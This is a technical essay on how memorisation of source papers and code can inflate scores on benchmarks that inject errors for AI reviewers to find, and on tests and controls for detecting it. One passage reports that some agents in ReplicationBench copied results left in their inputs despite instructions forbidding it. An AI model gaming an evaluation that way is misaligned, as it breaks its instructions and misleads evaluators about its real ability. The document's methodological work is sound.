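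The team designed one of the filters to remove easy errors, but it is also relevant to memorisation. In a fresh session, each injecting model received its own altered paper, was told that a claim had been broken, and searched for the error. The team discarded every error the model found, which removed about half of those that had reached that stage, 1,411 of Gemini's and 726 of GPT 5's. The filter discards an error whether the model found it by reasoning or by remembering the original.

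The filter would protect against memorisation by other models only as far as they remember the same papers as the injecting model, which did the searching. If GPT 5 remembers a paper and spots the change, the filter removes the item from GPT 5's half of the benchmark, but if Grok 4 remembers a different paper, it keeps its advantage on that paper. The filter can also leave the opposite bias, because when familiarity makes the injecting model overlook a change, the item passes as difficult. The filter therefore keeps the items on which that model's memory hurts its performance.

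The published scores allow a rough check. If the filter had removed many errors that only the injecting model could find, that model should do worse relative to its rivals on the errors it injected than on the other model's. GPT 5 led DeepSeek by 2.6 percentage points on the errors GPT 5 injected and by 4.7 points on Gemini's. Gemini trailed Claude by 1.6 points on the errors Gemini injected and by 1.9 points on GPT 5's. These differences are too small to suggest that knowledge peculiar to one model, whether from memory or not, had a large effect. The check is only rough because the two halves contain different papers and the injecting models searched the LaTeX source rather than the PDF.

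### SPOT: when the correction is public

Benchmarks of natural errors have a different exposure problem, because the errors themselves may already have been reported publicly. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built SPOT from 83 published papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. They drew on withdrawal comments on arXiv and on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. They kept only reports about papers from 2024 onwards that pinpointed an error readers could verify from the paper itself. Fifty-nine of the errors had led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a recorded one.

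When the error was already in the published paper, memorising the paper should make the error harder to notice. But the withdrawal comment, PubPeer post, authors' reply and correction notice can all describe the error, and a model that has memorised one of them can report it without checking the paper. No public notice describes an injected error until the builder releases the benchmark.

Son and colleagues started from 2024 because it lies beyond the training cutoff of GPT-4o, which they used to filter the reports. But they also tested newer models. According to the cutoffs that Xi and colleagues list, Claude Sonnet 3.7's training data ran to November 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to January 2025, so both could have seen papers and notices from 2024. However, over eight runs, models rarely found the same errors again, while a model that remembered a notice would probably name the same error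 each time. This is evidence against widespread recall of notices, though recall could still have affected a few items.

### Why a date filter can fail

A date filter compares the date of the original with the training cutoff of the model, and either date can mislead.

A paper's contents often become public before the date on the paper. Authors post preprints, give talks, put slides online and publish conference abstracts, sometimes a year or more before the final version. Using the first preprint date, as Xi and colleagues did, is much safer than using the journal date, but it misses versions posted elsewhere. For example, ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, makes submissions public during review. A paper that ICLR turned down in January 2025 and ICML then accepted could have been online since the previous autumn, even if its authors waited until February to post it on arXiv.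 For an injected change, the safe date is the earliest one on which the detail being altered appeared anywhere. If a conference abstract from 2023 already gave the trial's size as 412 patients, that number has been public since 2023, even if the full report was published in 2026.

The model's cutoff is also an imperfect guide, as Xi and colleagues mention in a footnote, because it usually describes pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers do not promise that the later stages, which teach the model to follow instructions and reason, used nothing newer. Those stages can also introduce test material directly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) examined the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish everything it learns from. They found at least 49.5% of the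 test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the data for one of the last stages. Olmo's developers had reported its score on that benchmark and have since removed the error.

Some developers state no training cutoff. Among the ten models that Paina and colleagues tested, GLM 5.3 Flash, Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no stated cutoff, so the team could not rule out that these models had learned of the bug fixes in training. In such cases, the builder can instead choose only originals that appeared after the model's release date.

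Even a sound filter will stop working, because next year's models will have later training cutoffs. SciConBench, which tests whether AI agents can draw correct conclusions from medical and scientific studies, adds new samples every month to deal with this. The same approach would work for injected errors, and Xi and colleagues propose it for FLAWS, but it would take many attempts because only 5% of the errors that GPT 5 generated passed their filters.

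### Near-duplicates in meaning

A document can be newer than the model and still contain only what the model has already read in other words. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "soft contamination" for training on semantic duplicates of test items. They count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a function that does the same job with different code and variable names.

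To find these pairs in Olmo 3's data, they converted texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. They searched all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, then used a language model to judge whether the closest matches were real duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

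Standard cleaning methods, which mostly search for shared strings of text, together removed only 10.9% of the duplicates for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP. The most effective single method removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. A benchmark builder who finds none of the original's exact sentences in a training corpus therefore has little evidence that the original's content is absent.

To measure how such training affects scores, the team then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark, with worked answers by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. MuSR is a set of reasoning problems written as stories.

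| Benchmark and score before training | Trained on | Score on the half with duplicates | Score on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, 66.0% | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, 66.0% | Semantic duplicates (loosest kind) | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, 36.9% | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP, 46.4% | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% |
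| MBPP, 46.4% | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Olmo's scores on MuSR rose by about 20 points on both halves, including problems for which it had seen no duplicate. It seems to have learned how to do that kind of problem, but its scores on a second benchmark of detective stories did not change. That is weak evidence, because Olmo was close to guessing on that benchmark throughout. Semantic duplicates had almost no effect on ZebraLogic scores, and one combination of rewrites lowered them.

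In a more realistic trial, the team mixed four duplicates of each item in one half of MuSR into 10,000 ordinary training examples. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than versions trained without the duplicates. The rate of duplication came from an estimate for MBPP, whose exercises are so generic that versions of them are widespread. Few research papers can have so many equivalents.

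None of these experiments involved finding errors, and the definition of a semantic duplicate needs some adjustment to fit that task. A model that has seen a hundred list-flattening functions will easily find a bug injected into one in a benchmark, but it would do equally well on a colleague's new code, so these duplicates don't distort the score. The harmful duplicates contain a detail specific to the original, such as the number of patients in a trial. A builder can look for them by searching for that detail together with the names of the drug and the investigators, rather than for sentences from the paper.

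The gains on untouched items also suggest that a model trained on one released set of altered papers might learn the builder's habits, such as favouring swapped comparisons or errors in the abstract, and then do better on new items from the same source. Fresh originals would not prevent this. It is unknown whether this happens with injected errors, but a builder who keeps adding items would be wise to vary the injection method as well as the papers.

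### Unpublished work and work written for the benchmark

Unpublished work avoids most of these difficulties if it has stayed offline, so the builder should ask the owners about earlier talks, abstracts and drafts. It is also the most realistic choice, since reviewers have to deal with new manuscripts and private code. The owners have to agree to let someone alter their work and show it to commercial models, and they may want it kept confidential. Such agreements are possible, and SWE-bench Pro took some of its problems from the private code of start-up companies with their consent. Making sure that the original is correct is harder, because nobody outside the project has reviewed it, and the builder has to pay an expert to check it before injecting any errors.

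Writing the original from scratch gives the builder the most control, but it is slow. Xi and colleagues describe an early example in which Liu and Shah (2023) constructed 13 papers by hand, each with one deliberate error. With only 13 papers, one more correct answer raises the score by almost eight percentage points.

*SciReview*, a benchmark from 2026, comes close to this approach. Each task starts from a research text by an expert. A specialist in the field then injects a few plausible errors with serious consequences and records why each is wrong. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm disqualified the whole run. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under the same rule.

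*SciReview* excludes errors that a reader could catch by looking up a fact, and argues that the remaining errors can therefore be found only by re-deriving the claims from the text. This holds only if the texts were unpublished, because a model that remembers the original can find an error by comparing the two versions. Both abstracts call the texts "expert-authored" without stating whether the experts wrote them for the benchmark or had already published them, so the benchmark cannot yet serve as evidence of how models perform on texts they have not seen. *SciReview* also sorts the errors by how many of three leading models found them, and presents this as a way to locate the boundary between memorisation and generalisation. Agreement between models can't locate that boundary on its own, because all three may find an error either because it is easy to reason out or because they remember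 the text.

Newly written work can also contain errors. People wrote CLEVER's 161 reference specifications for the benchmark, and auditors judged 80 of them faulty. But a builder who writes new work can keep each piece small enough for tests, a proof checker or several independent readers to cover completely. Pieces that small tend to be like textbook exercises, which resemble material every model was trained on.

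Security contests have used both unpublished and well-known programs. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016. Automated systems had to find and repair flaws in programs commissioned for the contest, which ran on a simplified operating system that was also built for it. No competitor could have seen the programs before, but the results were little guide to performance on ordinary software. For the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, DARPA wanted systems that could protect the code on which public infrastructure depends, so the organisers injected flaws into well-known open-source projects and accepted that the originals would be in language models' training data. The systems also found real flaws that the organisers had not injected.

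Builders of security benchmarks for language models face the same choice. Paina and colleagues note that Cybench uses only artificially constructed targets, whereas CyberGym-E2E and BountyBench use real vulnerabilities in real projects. For a benchmark with injected changes, the contests suggest using two sets of originals. A small set of newly written or unpublished originals can show what a model finds without relying on memory. A larger public set covers the size and disorder of real work, with a procedure for crediting genuine errors that the builder did not inject.

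## Testing whether a model knows the original

A given model will usually have memorised some of the public originals in a set but not others. The benchmark builder can test for this before asking the model to review anything. The usual method is a *continuation test*, in which the model sees the opening of a passage and writes the rest. If it reproduces wording that it could hardly have guessed, it has probably memorised the passage.

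### The continuation test, step by step

1. Select distinctive passages. Thousands of papers state that all participants gave written consent, so a model can complete that sentence without having read this paper. A sentence that names the hospitals, the dose and the recruitment dates is much harder to guess. The selection should include the passage with the detail that the builder plans to change.
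2. Show the model the opening of each passage in a new conversation. The text should come from the original, and it should stop before the detail.
3. Ask the model to continue the text word for word. Fix the length of the continuation and the number of attempts in advance.
4. Score how similar the continuation is to the original. The strictest score counts only exact matches. A looser one counts how many edits would turn one text into the other, so that a missing comma doesn't hide an otherwise perfect match.
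5. Repeat the first four steps on comparable text that the model cannot have seen, such as passages of the same length from the same sections of newer papers in the same journal.

The second step is easy to get wrong with papers, because they repeat information. A trial report may give the number of patients in the abstract, the methods and the first table. If the opening already contains the number, the model can copy it.

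### Why the test needs comparison text

An extreme case of copying shows why the fifth step is necessary. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry and told it to repeat them exactly. It succeeded on 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries written after its training cutoff, so the success rate doesn't measure memorisation. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for evidence that the model had memorised most of Wikipedia.

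Even a plausible test can count a sentence as memorised when the model never saw it in training. One published method searches for a string of tokens that makes the model produce a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter. Using a slightly relaxed criterion, Cooper and colleagues found a shorter prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then did the same with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

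The length of the continuation also matters. In another experiment, the team gave the base version of OLMo 2 32B 50 tokens from each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages in its training data and from each of 5,000 newer passages. When the model had to produce the next 10 tokens, it matched 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.84% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was just good guessing. When it had to produce the next 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, in a passage that turned out to contain text from the training data.

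Comparison text also gives the builder a threshold. Cooper and colleagues count how many of the *N* comparison passages score at least as high as the passage under test, and calculate

*p* = (1 + that number) / (*N* + 1).

Suppose a model's continuation of a trial report has a similarity of 0.93 to the original, and none of 19 comparison passages scores above 0.41. Then *p* = 1/20 = 0.05. If two comparison passages had scored 0.93 or more, *p* would be 3/20 = 0.15. With 19 passages, *p* cannot be lower than 0.05, so a benchmark builder who wants 0.01 needs at least 99 passages.

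The threshold limits false alarms for each passage separately, so a builder who tests 100 originals that the model has never seen, at a threshold of 0.05, should expect to class about five of them as memorised. The calculation also assumes that the original and the comparison passages would be equally easy to continue for a model that had seen none of them. If the original is a formulaic methods section and the comparison passages come from discussion sections, the original may score higher just because it is more predictable.

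Even text from after the cutoff can contain older material. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with a later novel by the same author, and had to remove passages in which the later book quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". New papers also reuse old methods paragraphs. Old text among the comparison passages raises the threshold, so the builder will miss some memorised originals but won't wrongly conclude that a model has memorised one. Some originals, such as the Sherlock Holmes stories, have no close match because their author is dead. Cooper and colleagues suggest using more general text in such cases and stating the claim more cautiously.

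### BOBA-Bench: continuing code from 140 projects

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) applied a continuation test to recent models. Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, takes its tasks from the histories of 140 public Python projects. A coding agent receives 20 requests in a row, each building on the code it wrote for the earlier ones, and hidden tests check the result. A date filter could not protect the benchmark, because only one of its 4,404 distinct requests is newer than the earliest training cutoff the researchers compared.

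The researchers showed each model the first 40% of a block of code that the project's developers had changed, and asked it to write the rest. They counted a continuation as near-verbatim if its similarity to the real code was at least 0.9. They repeated the test on other code from the same projects, some written before the model's cutoff and some after. The difference in the table is adjusted for the project each block came from, so it doesn't exactly equal the gap between the two rates.

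| Model | Near-verbatim / answered | Benchmark code | Other code from before the cutoff | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 / 407 | 19.2% | 13.8% | +4.0 (−1.7 to +10.2) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 19 / 126 | 15.1% | 14.5% | +0.6 (−8.5 to +9.7) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38 / 270 | 14.1% | 8.7% | +2.6 (−3.9 to +9.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 / 406 | 4.9% | 3.2% | +1.6 (−0.8 to +4.1) |
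| GPT-6 Astra | 7 / 407 | 1.7% | 1.7% | −0.1 (−2.1 to +1.7) |
| GPT-6.1 | 6 / 407 | 1.5% | 1.2% | +0.3 (−1.3 to +1.8) |
| GPT-5.6 | 5 / 406 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0 (−1.6 to +1.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 / 274 | 1.1% | 0.0% | +1.2 (0.0 to +3.2) |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 / 395 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.0 (−1.0 to +1.0) |
| Kimi K3 | 3 / 407 | 0.7% | 0.9% | −0.4 (−1.7 to +0.8) |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 / 97 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |

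Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 of its 78 blocks exactly. Cuadron and Gupta conclude that Opus 5.5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 have memorised code from these projects. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models did about as well on the benchmark's code as on code written after their cutoffs, so the test provides no evidence that they had memorised it.

Code from after the cutoff shows how often a model can predict the rest of a block without having seen it. Code from before the cutoff shows whether the model has memorised the benchmark's code better than the rest of the project, as it might if the benchmark had leaked into training. No model clearly had. Memorisation could still affect a benchmark built by injecting errors into these projects, because a model may have memorised the whole project equally well, including the original code.

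Opus 5 refused about a third of the requests to reproduce source code. It answered 270, while Opus 5.5 answered 407, so Opus 5's continuation rate of 14.1% covers only part of the sample. Over 407 requests, its rate would be 9.3% if it could have continued none of the blocks it refused, and 43% if it could have continued all of them. The true rate is probably not close to either figure, but the wide range shows that a continuation test can establish little when a model often refuses.

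Memorising a project did not measurably help the models complete the benchmark's tasks. Opus 5.5 completed all the requests 4.6 percentage points less often on the 56 projects whose code it had reproduced than on the others, and Fable 5 did so 7.2 points less often on the 19 it had reproduced. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 did better on the projects they had reproduced, by 8.9 points (33 projects) and 10.6 points (18 projects). The 95% intervals for these differences all include zero, but they are wide (−7.3 to +28.4 points for Opus 4.8). As Cuadron and Gupta point out, a nonsignificant difference does not show that two groups are equivalent.

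The models seem to have seldom used what they had memorised in their solutions. For the 27 blocks that Opus 5.5 had reproduced exactly, its solutions contained only 20% of the original lines on average. By that stage the agent was often building on its own earlier code, where the developers' lines may no longer have fitted. A model looking for an injected change does not have this problem, because the artefact matches the original almost everywhere.

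### BenchChecker: what a model's text output can reveal

BenchChecker, the tool by Wu and colleagues that found many fixes in public training data, needs only the text a model writes, so it works on commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. It first tests whether the model has trained on a project, then checks whether the fix for a particular bug was in the project's code at the time.

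For the project test, the model is given a piece of code that stops just before a chosen word, and scores a hit if any of its responses contains that word. Wu and colleagues choose the pieces by three criteria. The code and the missing word must form a pattern that occurs several times in the project, because models remember repeated text best. The word must be rare in other projects. It must also be hard to guess from the code before it, which the team measures by how badly a small language model predicts it. Suitable patterns include copied blocks of code, licence notices, and pairs of unusual names that keep appearing together.

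All three criteria matter. When the team tested StarCoder-15B, a code model with public training data, on the projects in SWE-bench Verified, the full method flagged every project in the training data and no others. Without the search for repeated patterns, it flagged only 43% of the projects in the training data. Without the requirement for rare words, it wrongly flagged 49% of the projects outside the training data, and without the check for hints, it wrongly flagged 32%.

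A binomial test then gives the probability of getting at least that many hits by chance. If a model that has never seen the project hits each word with probability *P*₀, the probability of *k* or more hits in *n* trials is

*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *P*₀^*i* (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* trials out of *n*. With a chance rate of 0.1, a model should get about 2 hits in 20 trials. Suppose that it gets 6:

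- exactly 6 hits: 0.0089
- exactly 7 hits: 0.0020
- 8 or more hits: 0.0004

These add up to about 0.011, so a model that had never seen the project would do this well about once in 90 tests.

The result depends heavily on the chance rate. Wu and colleagues found that about 0.08 worked best for Python but about 0.2 for Java, whose code follows more regular patterns and is easier to guess. At a rate of 0.2, the same 6 hits in 20 give *p* = 0.20, which is no evidence. The chance rate should therefore come from comparison text. In their study of commercial models, Wu and colleagues estimated it for each model on projects newer than its cutoff. They also give more weight to hits on rare, unpredictable words, and they remove near-duplicate questions because the formula treats the trials as independent.

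The second part of BenchChecker compares the fix with the last public version of the project before the training cutoff, and runs the benchmark's tests if the code looks different. If that version still contained the fix and the model trained on the project, the tool labels the item contaminated. Because this part never questions the model, the label is evidence that the model was exposed to the fix, but not that it memorised it.

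Wu and colleagues validated BenchChecker on three models trained on The Stack v2 (StarCoder-15B, StarCoder2-15B and CodeGen2-16B), because they could check which benchmark items were in that dataset. Across six benchmarks, BenchChecker distinguished contaminated items from clean ones with an AUC of around 0.9 and wrongly flagged at most 10% of the clean items. Four older methods based on token probabilities had AUCs close to 0.5, which is chance level. These methods often recognised whole projects but failed on individual fixes, partly because their scores hardly move when a fix changes one value in a line. An injected change can be just as small, so a high average probability for a passage does not show that the model knows the detail in question.

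In the project test, 90% of the false alarms came from new projects that had copied older code. The Poe quotations in the novel posed the same problem. A builder should therefore look for reused material before treating a new project as unseen.

Every commercial model the team examined tested positive for knowledge of the projects in both SWE-bench Verified and the Java tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar benchmark. The team therefore chose which tasks to remove based only on the history of the code. After the removal, the best submission to SWE-bench Verified solved 130 of 174 tasks (74.7%), compared with 394 of 500 (78.8%) before. Across the ten leading submissions, the overall solve rate fell by at most 11.8% in relative terms. On Multi-SWE-bench, the largest relative fall was 55.9%, for a submission using Llama 4 that solved 20 of 128 tasks before the removal and 4 of 58 after.

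The larger falls on harder tasks come from small samples. One submission based on Claude 4 Sonnet solved 14 of the 42 SWE-bench Verified tasks that should take a person one to four hours, and 6 of the 25 that remained after the removal. That is a relative fall of 28%, but one more solved task would have made it 16%. The remaining items are also unusual. Most of the fixes date from before 2023, so an item typically counts as clean because later developers removed or rewrote the fixed code. An older copy of the project in a model's training data could still contain that code. Wu and colleagues estimate that such cases make up about 3% of the Python items and 10% of the Java items in The Stack v2. They recommend excluding every item from a detected project when a model was trained on complete project histories.

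A benchmark builder who injects errors into programs can use the same approach with less work, because the original is the code before the change. The builder tests whether the model knows the project and checks that the relevant lines were public before the cutoff. The test of whether the model knows the project is harder to adapt to papers, because a single paper repeats fewer distinctive phrases than a large program does.

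### Knowledge that a continuation test misses

A model that fails a continuation test may still know the original. Cooper and colleagues say this of their own test, and their experiment with books shows one reason. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce each 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*, and used the highest probability from a newer novel by the same author as a threshold. Stretches above the threshold covered 68.5% of the book, but many of their probabilities were so low that the model would reproduce only 12.3% of the book in 100,000 attempts per stretch. A benchmark builder who sees only the model's text would miss the rest, even though the model gives the original wording a far higher probability than chance would explain.

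A model can also know what a text says without knowing how it says it. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, looked for functions that a model reproduces in behaviour but not in wording. They gave four open models the name and inputs of a function from their training data, along with some of the preceding code, and had them write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on the same inputs, usually ten of them. A function counted as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

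- the two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs
- their wording overlapped too little to count as a near-verbatim copy
- a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model from before it trained on that data, did not produce a function with the same behaviour

The reference model serves the same purpose as the comparison text, because many functions have an obvious solution that a competent model will find without having seen it. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the dataset. Measured against the same reference models, 0.3–1.0% were memorised nearly verbatim. A test of wording alone missed over 90% of the functions that the behavioural test flagged. These percentages apply to functions that a language model had selected for containing meaningful logic, so they aren't rates for code in general.

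For finding errors, remembering what the original says is as useful as remembering its exact text. A model that remembers that a function gives a discount from 100 items upwards can notice when the altered version requires more than 100, even if it can't recite any of the code. For a paper, the builder can test this knowledge by asking for a detail directly, such as how many patients a named trial enrolled. The builder should also ask about comparable trials that the model can't have seen, since round numbers are easy to guess. A quiz that asks the model to pick the verbatim passage from a set of altered versions can also detect knowledge that a continuation test misses.

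Whether a model recalls a text also depends on the prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested three models whose complete training data they could search. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, the longest stretch that a continuation shared with the training data averaged 25–32 tokens. The average fell to 13–18 tokens when the prompt was an everyday sentence or a new sentence on a similar subject, neither of which was designed to elicit training data.

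In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the models reproduced at least as much training text when given no prompt or a single common word as when given a prefix from the training data. Most of this text occurs many times in training data, as licences, code and templates do. The amount of text a model reproduces therefore depends on the kind of text as much as on how hard someone tries to extract it.

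The low figures for everyday sentences may not apply to benchmarks with injected changes. A reviewer's instructions also contain no training text, but the model reads them together with the artefact, which contains long stretches of the original. A review therefore resembles a prompt from the training data more than an everyday question, although the model has to criticise the text instead of continuing it. Barmina and colleagues did not test this combination, so their results do not show how often a model recalls the original while reviewing an altered copy.

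A model may refuse to reproduce a text for copyright reasons but still use its knowledge of the text in a review, so a refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks that knowledge. Rephrasing the request can help, as can asking about a single fact, which doesn't require the model to recite anything. The builder should record refusals separately from wrong answers and report the number of refusals for both the original and the comparison text.

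### Signs of recall in the answers themselves

A benchmark's builder can also search the model's work for signs that it remembered the original. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReproBAIT*, a study of whether coding agents can rebuild AI tools for biology from a paper or its abstract. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. The code for two of the three tools is public, so the agents' models could have seen it in training.

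Muthupandiyan and colleagues checked for memorisation in two ways. They had a language model read the transcripts of the agents' work and look for knowledge the agents already had before starting. They also reconstructed the code each agent wrote and measured how much of it exactly matched the public code. They report "moderate evidence consistent with memorisation", which varied between agents, and say the checks cannot show how much memorisation contributed to the results.

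Both checks suit benchmarks with injected changes. The builder can search the transcripts for mentions of the published version or its authors, or for facts that do not appear in the artefact. A match with the original is the strongest evidence of memorisation when the model could not have worked out the answer. A correct answer of 240 patients in the first trial report is not evidence, because the model can calculate that number from the report. If the model corrects 214 to 412 in a report that gives no way to work out the number, it has almost certainly seen the original.

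A lack of such signs is weaker evidence, because a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it. Exact matches in code can also happen by chance, since two programmers who implement the same published method will write some of the same lines. Evaluators can again check for this by comparison, for example with solutions by a model that finished training before the code was public.

### A rule for classing each original

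The builder can place each original in one of three classes for each model:

- *Known*: the model does better on the original than on the comparison text, by a margin fixed in advance, or it supplies a detail of the original that it could not have guessed or worked out.
- *Not shown to be known*: the model answered enough questions to give a result, but did no better than the comparison text would predict. This class doesn't mean that the original is new to the model.
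- *Untestable*: the builder can find no suitable comparison text, or refusals and cut-off answers could change the verdict.

To apply the last condition, the builder calculates *p* twice, first counting every refusal as a miss and then as a hit. If the two results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the original is untestable. The table shows this for 20 passages, a chance rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.05.

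| Hits | Misses | Refusals | *p* if refusals are misses | *p* if refusals are hits | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 | Known |
| 6 | 9 | 5 | 0.011 | below 0.0001 | Known |
| 3 | 17 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | Not shown to be known |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 0.32 | 0.0004 | Untestable |

If a model knows the original, it is worth recording separately whether it knew the detail that the builder changed. The builder also has to repeat the test for every new model.

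## Measuring how much of a score comes from knowing the original

A continuation test can show that a model knows an original, but not how many of its correct answers came from memory, because the model may still have found the injected changes by checking. To measure that, a benchmark builder needs controls, which are extra runs that each remove one possible explanation for a correct answer.

| Control | What the model reviews | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
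|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | A title or summary, without the altered text | The model repeats a leaked answer or guesses the builder's habits | Whether it compares the text with a remembered original |
| Unchanged original | The artefact before the change | The model would flag that passage anyway | Why it flags the altered version more often |
| Harmless edit | The artefact with a correct edit by the same tool | The tool's wording gives the change away | Whether the model notices a difference and ignores it |
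| Unpublished originals | Altered copies of known and of unpublished work | Reasoning alone explains the score on known work | Whether the two sets are equally difficult |

The first three controls take little work because the builder already has most of the material. The fourth is the hardest to do well, but it is the only one that directly measures the effect on the score.

### Asking for the error without showing it

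In the first control, the model gets only the title of the trial report, perhaps with a summary, and has to name the error in an altered copy that it can't see. If it answers correctly, it may have learned the released benchmark item together with its answer, or it may have guessed because the inserted errors are predictable. For example, if most of the changes in a benchmark affect sample sizes, "the number of patients" is a good guess for any trial. Running the same prompt on the titles of unpublished reports shows how often guessing works.

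A model that has memorised the report can still fail this test, because it isn't shown that 412 has been changed to 214. To test whether the model compares the text with its memory of the original, the builder can add the altered sentence but leave out everything the model would need to check it. An answer of 412 then suggests that the model remembers the original, while an answer that 214 is small for such a trial may rest on general knowledge.

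The summary must not contain the original detail either. In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) removed the results from 20 published astrophysics papers and asked AI agents to reproduce them across 111 tasks. When the researchers left the results in as an experiment, some agents scored at least 15–20% higher by copying them, although the instructions forbade it.

The same benchmark includes a test much like the first control. Ye and colleagues took away the agents' ability to run code, so that they could not do the analysis, and required a best guess for every task. The seven models still got between 1.8% and 8.3% of the answers right, compared with 14–22% when they could run code. The gap varied a lot between models:

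| Model | Score with code | Without code, no extended reasoning | Without code, with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 16% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 7.1% | 8.0% |

With code, o3 might have calculated many of the same answers correctly, and a model can guess some values from physics or from the rest of the manuscript. The test therefore does not show that half of o3's score came from memory. The test can also miss some uses of memory, because an agent that half remembers a result may be unable to state it but still use it to choose between two calculations that give different answers. Ye and colleagues think leakage is not a concern in their setup, but say the rates are not a strict upper bound on contamination. Their view seems better supported for GPT-5 than for o3.

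### Counting alarms on the unchanged original

In the second control, the model reviews the original under the same instructions as the altered copy, and the builder counts how often it flags the passage that was changed in the copy. If a model flags the sample size in 30% of the altered reports and 12% of the originals, up to 12 of those 30 percentage points may have nothing to do with the change.

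A reviewer that makes many comments will comment on some altered passages by chance. In Litvak's benchmark of psychology papers, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning found 66 of the 100 errors but made 704 comments on the ten papers. The systems that found more errors generally made more comments too. Litvak did not run the unaltered papers and acknowledges that the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, so nobody can tell how many of the 66 passages GPT-5.5 would have criticised without the errors.

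*Auditing AI peer reviewers* includes clean copies, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. Other models judged each objection the reviewers raised to these copies. In astrophysics, under 9% of each system's objections were clearly false, except for two small models trained on reviews. Across the stronger systems, objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

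The false-alarm rate is the share of a model's objections that are wrong. To measure the effect of memory, a benchmark builder should instead use the share of unchanged passages that the model flags. A model that questions every sample size for good reasons would have no false alarms, but it would get credit for every altered sample size without detecting any of the alterations.

Models that correct ordinary prose also edit text that has no errors. *CLFEC* (2026) tests models on correcting Chinese professional writing, and includes some error-free text. With one method that supplied retrieved documents, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.15 edits per 100 characters of that text, more than the 0.72 needed to correct the set with the most errors.

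Some of the errors a model flags in an unchanged original will be real. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. But whether a flag is correct doesn't matter for measuring memory. If the model flags the same passage with and without the injected error, the flag is no evidence that it noticed that error.

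Memorisation may also affect this control, because a model that recognises the original may treat it as correct and raise fewer alarms than it would on an unpublished manuscript. The model would then look more precise than it is on new work. The builder should therefore report alarms separately for known and unpublished originals.

### Harmless edits made by the same tool

An altered passage can stand out because of how it is written. When a language model inserts an error, the new sentence may be smoother or vaguer than its neighbours. Some tools also damage the text. A manual audit in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* describes an edit that replaced only part of a number, turning 5 × 10⁻⁶ into 5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶. A reader can see that this expression is malformed without following the paper's argument.

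Such slips can be easier to find than real flaws. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the mildest "general" errors were typos and repeated words, and those one level up were serious problems, such as methods that contradict the results. On the machine-learning papers, the systems found an average of 71% of the typos and repetitions and 45% of the more serious errors.

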